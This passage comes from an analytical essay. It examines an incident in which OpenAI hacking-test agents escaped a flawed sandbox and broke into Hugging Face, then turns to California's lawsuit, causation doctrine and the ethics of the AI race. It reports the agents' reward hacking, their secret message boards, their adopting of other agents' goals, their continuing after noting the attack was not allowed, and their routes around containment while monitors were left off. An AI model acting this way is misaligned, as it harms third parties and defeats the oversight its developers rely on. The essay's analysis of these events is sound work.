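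OpenAI's technical report places more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but the two accounts are compatible. In both, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing suggests that they were trying to harm Hugging Face or to escape for its own sake.

The METR investigation has limits as evidence. It mostly covered one week, it relied on AI models to read over a thousand very long transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained that the investigators weren't allowed to ask how or why the behaviour arose. The investigation is therefore useful evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but it provides little evidence about why training produced such agents or why OpenAI ran the tests the way it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent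 root cause investigations* reports that METR wants inquiries into such causes to become routine.

### What different people blame

OpenAI's explanation starts with four kinds of misaligned behaviour in the models: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Its evidence is a review of training records, in which cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got a high score.

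Several agents also noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably not allowed and then continued, which is misalignment in the ordinary sense.

Another commenter on the METR report argued that the test itself, ExploitGym, was a significant cause, because it told models to hack and gave many of them tasks that nobody could complete honestly. That seems fair, though Wijk and colleagues say that the test's designers included the impossible tasks by mistake.

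Weak isolation is the second possible cause, and most of the evidence for it also comes from OpenAI's technical report. Many test environments shared one package service and one set of credentials for it, and the service had previously unknown flaws. A better sandbox might have contained the agents. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the investigators doubt security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

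The first two explanations are also hard to separate. OpenAI trained the main model during the weeks when agents could already leave messages and reach the internet through the package service. Training in the leaky sandbox therefore probably helped the model learn the habits it later used to escape the repaired one. The smoking and asbestos calculations assumed that neither cause affects the other, which is not true here.

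Public officials have mostly blamed OpenAI's decisions. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". A coalition of 15 states made a similar complaint, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. (That press release describes the model as "released", which is wrong in the usual sense, since it was an internal prototype.)

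OpenAI's own account supports much of the criticism, though "complete" is an exaggeration. The company already had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

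OpenAI also had several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what this meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
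| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the package service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked some routes |

On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The agents had a new message board the next day.

OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some of the safeguards. To find out how dangerous a model could be, a developer has to switch off the filters that stop it from hacking, so the test was itself a kind of safety work. But that doesn't explain the lack of a monitor, because software that only watches an agent need not change its score. OpenAI didn't say in its post why it left the monitor off.

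The final explanation, pressure to move fast, comes mainly from California. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Bonta repeated the point in a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The evidence is that OpenAI kept testing despite signs that its sandboxes didn't work.

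That is evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of haste, but not of a race. The complaint's opening paragraphs mention the growing pace of AI development but name no rival, and OpenAI's post doesn't mention competitive pressure. The tests may have resumed on 7 July because someone was in a hurry, or because the people in charge thought they had fixed the problem.

In the earlier notation, *n* seems to have been small, at least for the monitoring, since OpenAI only had to extend software it already owned. The work it actually did, *r*, was even smaller. To blame the race, we would also need to know *c*, the care OpenAI would have taken without rivals. As with Uber, nobody has published good evidence of that. OpenAI did pause some of its training after the incident, at what it calls significant cost, even though it still had rivals. So competition did not make caution impossible, although such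 a large public embarrassment may have made caution much easier to justify.

The other three explanations all pass the but-for test, and OpenAI measured the effect of one of them, the absence of ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. In follow-up tests, adding these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If the same reduction applied to the real incident, the missing setup would have an attributable share above 99 percent. But a model that stopped when it couldn't complete a task would not have broken into Hugging Face either, so misalignment's share is also close to 100 percent.

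### California's complaint

Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court.

The complaint makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. The second is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it tests its models. That law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, whether or not they affect a competitor, and has nothing to do with AI races.

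California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Early news coverage, such as Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, described the models as having gone rogue. Bonta rejects this as science fiction. In his complaint, he calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

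To show that OpenAI knew of the danger, Bonta points out that the company has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that it ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That may not be the strongest evidence of foreseeability, because OpenAI could only have learned from incidents it knew about by early July, and the complaint says people identified several of the other incidents only after the Hugging Face attack. Those incidents suggest that the danger continues, which matters for an injunction, but the warnings in May and June are better evidence of foreseeability.

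The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. OpenAI's technical report says instead that the company's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that staff connected the alarm with the break-in the next day, after contacting Hugging Face about stolen credentials. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, so on either account OpenAI found out several days late.

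OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had worked hard to "understand and address misaligned model activity" since the incident, and cited the technical reports and stronger safeguards.

One side talks about misaligned models and the other about a reckless company. Krueger worried that talk of misaligned models would excuse developers, but in court it could make them easier to hold responsible. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a reward, as a long-standing problem that it has studied for years. A developer that understands its models may misbehave will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

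No court has yet ruled on any of this. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the case had hardly begun by early December. OpenAI's statements to the press are not its legal defence.

### What a court would ask about causation

California's two claims differ in how much causation the state has to prove. For the claim that OpenAI misled the public, the state has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive people, but not that they led to the break-in. OpenAI could therefore lose this claim even if the attack was a complete surprise. For the nuisance claim, the state does have to show a link between OpenAI's conduct and the danger to the public. The usual rules of causation would matter most if Hugging Face sued for negligence.

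In such a case, Hugging Face would first have to prove cause in fact, meaning that OpenAI's conduct contributed to the harm. California courts ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, which normally includes the but-for test. Testing the model without monitoring would probably qualify, if OpenAI is right about what its monitor would have caught. It makes no difference that the model's misalignment was also a cause.

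Hugging Face would then have to prove proximate cause, which mostly limits liability to harms of the kind that made the conduct careless. A standard example is an adult who hands a loaded gun to a small child. The adult is liable if the child shoots someone, but usually not if the child drops the gun and breaks someone's toe. The toe would have been fine if the adult had kept the gun, but giving a gun to a child is careless because of the risk of shooting.

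The Hugging Face break-in is an easy case by this test, because the main reason to sandbox a hacking agent is that it might otherwise hack somebody, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI could answer that the details were extraordinary. Its technical report describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorisation, and the agents used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers had known about. But the law usually requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. OpenAI's position is also weaker because this was not the agents' first escape. By 7 July, its staff had already seen agents use a message board, reach the internet and take control of the package service. The leaders who restarted the tests may not have understood all this, but courts often treat what employees learn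 through their work as known to the company.

### Can the AI's own act break the chain?

A superseding cause is a later event so independent and unexpected that courts no longer hold the first wrongdoer responsible. If courts treated an AI's decision as one, a developer could escape liability for the systems that are hardest to control.

The California Supreme Court considered a similar argument about a human in *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph* (1983). A drunk driver had veered off a busy road and hit a telephone booth, injuring the man inside, who said the door had jammed when he tried to get out. The companies responsible for the booth argued that they couldn't have foreseen this, though a car had hit an earlier booth at the same spot. The court held that a jury could reasonably disagree, and that the driver's recklessness didn't excuse the companies if a crash of that kind was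 one of the risks of putting a booth there.

If a drunk driver doesn't necessarily break the chain of causation, it is hard to see why an AI agent would. An agent isn't a legal person, so a court might treat it as a product that did damage rather than as an intervening actor. If a court did compare the agent to a person, the *Bigbee* reasoning would still apply, because the sandbox existed to prevent an escape.

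California has also largely settled the question by statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The statute refers to harm to the plaintiff, so it seems to fit a suit by Hugging Face better than one by the state. But a judge would probably be reluctant to accept this defense from OpenAI in the state's suit when the law would forbid it in a suit by Hugging Face.

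This removes one way the label could affect liability. A court could accept OpenAI's account of misalignment in full and still hold the company liable. Prosecutors in the Uber case had a human operator to charge, but in this case there was no operator between the company and its agents.

### Can rivals' conduct?

A race would be even less likely than the AI's behaviour to count as a superseding cause. A superseding cause generally has to come between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Pressure from a rival comes before that conduct and works only by influencing the defendant's decisions. The rivals also did not cause this break-in under the NESS test, because nothing they did was a necessary part of the conditions that produced it.

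Rivals' practices could still affect whether a court finds OpenAI careless, because courts consider what others in the same industry do. If every laboratory tested its models this way, the practice might look reasonable. Pusateri's remark that every major laboratory has the same problem could develop into this argument.

The classic reply is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US federal appeals court decision. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them back to shelter. Tug owners generally didn't supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, writing that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Under this ruling, custom is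 evidence of what is reasonable but not a complete defence.

The missing monitor is closely comparable to the radio, because it existed, it worked and OpenAI could have used it. The comparison is weaker for alignment itself. Nobody has a device that reliably stops a model from cheating, and a court can't fault a company for failing to install something that doesn't exist. But a court could ask whether OpenAI should have skipped the test, just as the tug owners could have stayed in port, or run it on computers with no route to the internet.

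Because the problem is common, it may also lead to more defendants rather than fewer. In the same month as California's suit, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same statute. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that all five know they have no reliable way to control their systems and keep making them more capable. If the plaintiffs can prove that, arguing that "everyone does it" would be closer to an admission than a defence. Such proof would also weaken OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, though California itself has sued only one of the five over such attacks.

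### When the race is evidence against the company

In another case in the same court, the plaintiffs do name a rival. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model he used, to 13 May 2024 because Google was due to present new AI products the next day. They say OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to meet that date.

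Here competition is evidence of fault. If the allegation is true, it suggests OpenAI knew what proper testing would involve and skipped some of it for commercial reasons, which is worse than not having thought about it. A jury might also see that choice as conscious disregard for safety, which can justify punitive damages.

Unlike in the Uber crash and the Hugging Face break-in, here we can estimate *c*, the work OpenAI would have done without the rival's launch, from the original testing schedule. The single week is *r*, and *n* remains uncertain. Even if the rushed launch was disgraceful, the Raines would have to show that it caused this death. That means showing that the extra months of testing would probably have uncovered the fault they complain of, and that OpenAI would then have fixed it.

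OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These arguments concern cause in fact and the user's own conduct.

Other plaintiffs have since made similar claims. Boone reports that by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General accuses them of putting speed to market and commercial gain ahead of users' safety, and of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. This claim is much vaguer than the Raines', because a general preference for speed doesn't show which safety work OpenAI would otherwise have done.

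California doesn't need to prove any such motive in the Hugging Face case, because testing dangerous models without adequate oversight would endanger the public just as much if OpenAI had no competitors. OpenAI's lawyers are unlikely to raise the motive themselves, but the state can now demand internal documents, and the decision to resume testing on 7 July is an obvious place to look. A message showing that someone restarted the tests to keep up with a rival would be the first real evidence that the race contributed to the break-in.

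## Safety promises that depend on rivals: does a race excuse the racer?

Nobody has published a message showing that OpenAI restarted its tests to keep up with a rival. But several AI companies have said in their public safety policies that they may take fewer precautions if their competitors do.

### Promises with an exception for rivals

OpenAI's version is in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI said when it updated the policy in April 2025 that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

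Other companies had already reserved similar rights. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic itself would then add little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

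Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral commitment in its original 2023 policy to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the company cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Time reports that Anthropic now promises to delay development if it both considers itself the leader of the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

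A laboratory's promise to stop when it is ahead applies when stopping sets it back least. In the two-laboratory case, the rivals are so close that neither may be far enough ahead to have to wait, so each could skip the second year of work without breaking its promise.

In these policies, unlike in the Uber and Hugging Face cases, the companies themselves say that *c*, the work they would do without rivals, may be higher than *r*, the work they will do when they have rivals. They have a motive to say this, since a company looks better if its competitors are the reason for its shortcuts. But they said it before any catastrophe, which makes it more credible than an excuse offered afterwards.

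OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's is a weak minimum. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10 and a model needs an 8. If the rival drops to 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet that condition. The condition about overall risk gives better protection, but OpenAI would judge its own compliance.

Anthropic has since slowed down a little without being ahead by any agreed measure. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the delay and the company might extend it in January. Close competition therefore doesn't rule out all restraint. But six weeks is much shorter than a year, and Anthropic can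 end the delay whenever it likes because it is voluntary.

### The dispute over Anthropic

The delay followed a change of mind that Amodei (2026) described in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had tried since its founding to follow a "middle way" between refusing to build AI, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. The company would build carefully, succeed commercially and make rivals compete on safety, a strategy he called a "race to the top". But over the previous few months he had become convinced that this was no longer enough, and that developers had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on the risks could keep up.

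Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its responsible scaling policy, from which it had removed the unilateral pause in February.

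On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and many academics and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They write that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and conclude that the company "is not a safe AI company". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers say that Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

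An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic had sought to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed, and that it remained true to that vision. Amodei's essay defends the company in much the same terms.

The two sides are partly using different standards. Anthropic compares itself with other developers, and its critics compare it with what its own warnings seem to require. Anthropic could be the most careful company in the race and still not be careful enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes roughly this view in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), where he writes that the company looks great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that if they are well beyond that reach, "things look rather grim for everyone". In the earlier notation, being more careful than a rival prevents a catastrophe only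 if *n*, the work needed, falls between what the two companies do.

It may seem unfair to single out Anthropic when its rivals are racing too, as the statement's organisers acknowledge. They say that Anthropic alone trades on a reputation for safety, so part of their charge is hypocrisy, which is bad but doesn't make a model more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three other companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Knowingly going ahead with something dangerous is worse than doing so in honest ignorance, but if critics blame only the companies that admit the danger, the others will learn to keep quiet.

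### "If we stop, someone worse goes ahead"

The usual defence of staying in the race has three premises. If a careful company stopped, a rival would build the dangerous system anyway. The result would be no better, and probably worse, because the rival is less careful. And a company at the front can influence its rivals and governments in ways an outsider can't.

There is decent evidence for the premise that at least some rivals would continue if one developer stopped. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, which investors will want to recover. President Trump has also said he won't slow AI down.

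But even if someone will build it eventually, they may not build it just as soon and just as badly. Greenblatt and Larsen's argument about leaked models, mentioned earlier, implies that some followers would slow down if the leader did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), writing mainly about states in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing may be justified if an opponent is certain to race. But they think this certainty is implausible, and that each side can influence what the other does.

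The case for racing can be set out as a prisoner's dilemma, with made-up payoffs that show only the order of preference. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better for each side whatever the other does, so a rival's promise to hold back is no reason to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is much more dangerous than these payoffs imply, even for the winner.

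When companies say they would be careful if their rivals were, they are describing a different game, like the one in Carlsmith's example, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In such a game, a believable promise from one side can change what the other does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. Praise is easy to give, but if they meant it, there is reason to doubt the premise that rivals would go ahead regardless.

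The premise about results depends on whether the careful company would replace the rival or operate alongside it. As an invented example, suppose the rival's system has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful company's has an independent 20 percent chance.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| The careful company stops and the rival releases | 30% |
| The careful company releases first and the rival never does | 20% |
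| Both release | 44% |

The third row may be the realistic comparison, because releasing a safer model does not usually stop anyone else from releasing a worse one. The familiar argument compares the first two rows. With these numbers, staying in the race lowers the risk only if the careful company has at least a 58 percent chance of keeping the rival's system off the market. If the rival had only a 60 percent chance of going ahead after the careful company stopped, stopping would leave a risk of 18 percent, lower than either outcome of staying in.

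The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up AI development, which then gives developers a reason to loosen their commitments further. If so, the careful company's presence could raise the rival's 30 percent. It could also lower it if, as Anthropic argues, staying at the front is the only way to study the most capable models and learn how to make them safe. That argument has some force, though it justifies building such models for research much better than it justifies selling them.

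Evidence on how AI companies influence each other's safety policies is mixed. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks over the following eight months, which looks like a race to the top. By early 2025 all three had exceptions that depended on rivals, which looks more like a race to the bottom. In July 2026, Axios published a report titled *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually abandoned bans on military uses and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work, so the companies with the stricter rule moved toward those without it.

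In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says he isn't sure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to "change the circumstances". This seems right. A company that says competition forces it to race has a special duty to use its influence to help end the race. If the charge that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills is correct, the lobbying damages this defence more than the racing does. Amodei's public call for a slower pace and for legislation counts in the company's favour.

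### Does the excuse change how people behave?

Economists have tested what people do when they can tell themselves the harm will happen anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered people money if they agreed to the killing of a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight of the group's mice died if even one member agreed.

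A refusal in the group saved the mice only if the other seven people also refused. If each of them had a 90 percent chance of refusing, all seven would refuse only about 48 percent of the time. If each had a 50 percent chance, all seven would refuse less than 1 percent of the time. People in groups were significantly more likely to take the money than people deciding alone. Falk and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment about charity, where it grew stronger when people repeated the task. People's beliefs about whether their own choice would matter were a main reason for the results.

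In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir gave people the chance to take a selfish action and varied whether someone else could take it if they declined. Having a possible replacement made no difference where a social norm clearly marked the action as immoral. Where there was no such norm, people were more likely to act selfishly if someone else could do it in their place.

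Participants in both studies played for small amounts of money, and executives with billions at stake may behave differently. The studies also measure how people act, not whether the excuse is justified. But if the second result applies to AI companies, a clear rule against releasing under-tested systems could weaken the replacement excuse even while competition continued. Safety policies with exceptions that depend on what rivals do may strengthen it, because staff can infer from them that the excuse is acceptable.

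### Two gunmen and a poisoner

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument against the excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. If we judge each act only by the difference it makes, we seem forced to say that neither shooter did anything wrong, which is absurd.

Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. The set has to exclude people who were not involved. Fred Astaire had nothing to do with the shooting, even though the victim would have lived if Astaire and the two gunmen had all acted differently. So Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If two laboratories release deadly systems on the same day, that group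 contains both, and neither can use the other as an excuse. The measure of responsibility discussed earlier gives each laboratory only half, but on Parfit's view having a second wrongdoer does not make either laboratory less responsible.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk has the same problem. Suppose ten developers each relax their safeguards because a reckless rival has already raised the danger, and each adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each could say that its own contribution wasn't meaningful, but together they have added nearly 10 points. Parfit would say they should ask what they are doing as a group.

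Parfit also describes a case that is more favorable to the careful company. A poisoner has given a man something that will soon kill him painfully. A second person can save someone else's life only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man, immediately and painlessly. The second person does it. Parfit thinks the second person does nothing wrong. If the poisoner had behaved differently, the second person would have too, so the poisoner alone is responsible for the death.

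This is roughly how a company sees itself when it says it joined the race only because others were already racing. The comparison would hold only if a rival was going to cause the catastrophe regardless, the company's involvement made things better, and the company was willing to stop if the rival did. Neither laboratory in the two-laboratory case qualifies. Each hurries because it fears the other, so neither is committed to the disaster as the poisoner is, and each would call itself the rescuer and the other the poisoner.

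Philosophers who judge each act by the difference it makes have good replies. In *Which Effects?* (1997), Frank Jackson argues that what a group does can be wrong even if no member's own act is. The two gunmen together did something terrible, and each may have had a wicked motive, but it doesn't follow that either could have made things go better by not shooting. Advice to a company should arguably depend on what that company can change. Someone who tells it to quit because the companies are acting wrongly as a group, even though quitting would leave the world more dangerous, seems to care more about avoiding guilt than about the victims.

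Shelly Kagan offers another reply in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), arguing that people in such situations usually don't know that their act makes no difference, so they should consider the chance that it does. Suppose a company's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and there is a 90 percent chance that rivals will cause one anyway. Releasing the system still raises the total chance of a catastrophe from 90 to 92 percent. Because the catastrophe could kill millions, those 2 percentage points are an enormous risk to take for a product launch.

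Jackson's and Parfit's views often agree in practice. Both condemn a company that releases a flawed system on the grounds that a rival probably would have. They can disagree when the company is sure that the rival would act, or when its own participation lowers the total risk. Jackson's view would then permit the company to continue, and Parfit's might too, if the company were like the person who acted after the poisoner. The strength of the excuse depends on the evidence for these premises, and the people who assess that evidence are mostly those who profit from accepting the excuse.

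### What the words suggest

Krueger thought the word "accident" excused developers, while Shah thought "structural" did, but both held qualified views. Shah agreed that "accident" can sound blameless in situations that aren't about deploying a product. Krueger worried that without the word "structural", people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

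Krueger never meant the structural explanation as an excuse. In the original post he says that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He adds that good intentions are no excuse. In November 2026 he signed the statement against Anthropic. So did Hendrycks, whose overview of catastrophic risks lists the AI race as a separate source of danger. Evidently people can think the race is the main problem and still blame a particular racer.

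Evan Murphy, commenting on Krueger's post, suggested calling such disasters "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless would decide the warning was about someone else. He also thought the word would draw attention to the developers' psychology and away from the properties of the AI. Both are good reasons why a risk's name shouldn't assign blame. An investigator can report that a misaligned system caused the damage after a race cut short its testing, and argue separately about who was reckless.

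### Who ends up with the blame

A race could remove a company's blame only if the company had no reasonable alternative. People sometimes excuse a person who does wrong under a serious threat, such as a gun to the head. An AI company risks losing money, influence and perhaps its independence, which is hardly the same. Its researchers can also usually find other work. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, told Mills that the researchers and other employees who help scale up AI models "are doing something wrong".

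Competitive pressure can still reduce blame. Skipping safety work for slightly more profit is worse than skipping it out of a sincere, well-founded fear that a reckless rival will win. The excuse is therefore weakest for the developer in the lead, which has more time to spare and, if it presses on, gives everyone behind it a reason to hurry. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one.

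Governments share the blame if they could have ended the race and didn't. Unlike any single company, a government can make every domestic developer do the second year of work at the same time, so that none of them loses by being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the risks of AI depend heavily on the people who build it and "the societies that govern it". That is true, although it is also convenient for a chief executive to say. On the question of who should set the pace, Karpf says the industry shouldn't regulate itself, which also puts more of the burden on governments.

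Blaming a government doesn't necessarily reduce the company's blame, because blame isn't a fixed quantity. The surveyed experts gave both high responsibility ratings. If two drivers race through a city that doesn't enforce its speed limits and kill someone, the city has failed badly, but the drivers are as guilty as they would be if it had enforced them. The company would be less to blame if a government had ordered it to hurry, and more to blame if it had lobbied against the rules that would have slowed everyone down.

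Governments also use the replacement excuse. According to Mills, Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and officials who oppose slowing down often say that China would go ahead. Like companies, they need evidence that the rival would go ahead regardless and that holding back would not lead to a better result. Companies can ask their government to bind their competitors, but the United States and China would have to agree to bind each other. A government that never seriously tried to negotiate such an agreement would have a poor excuse.
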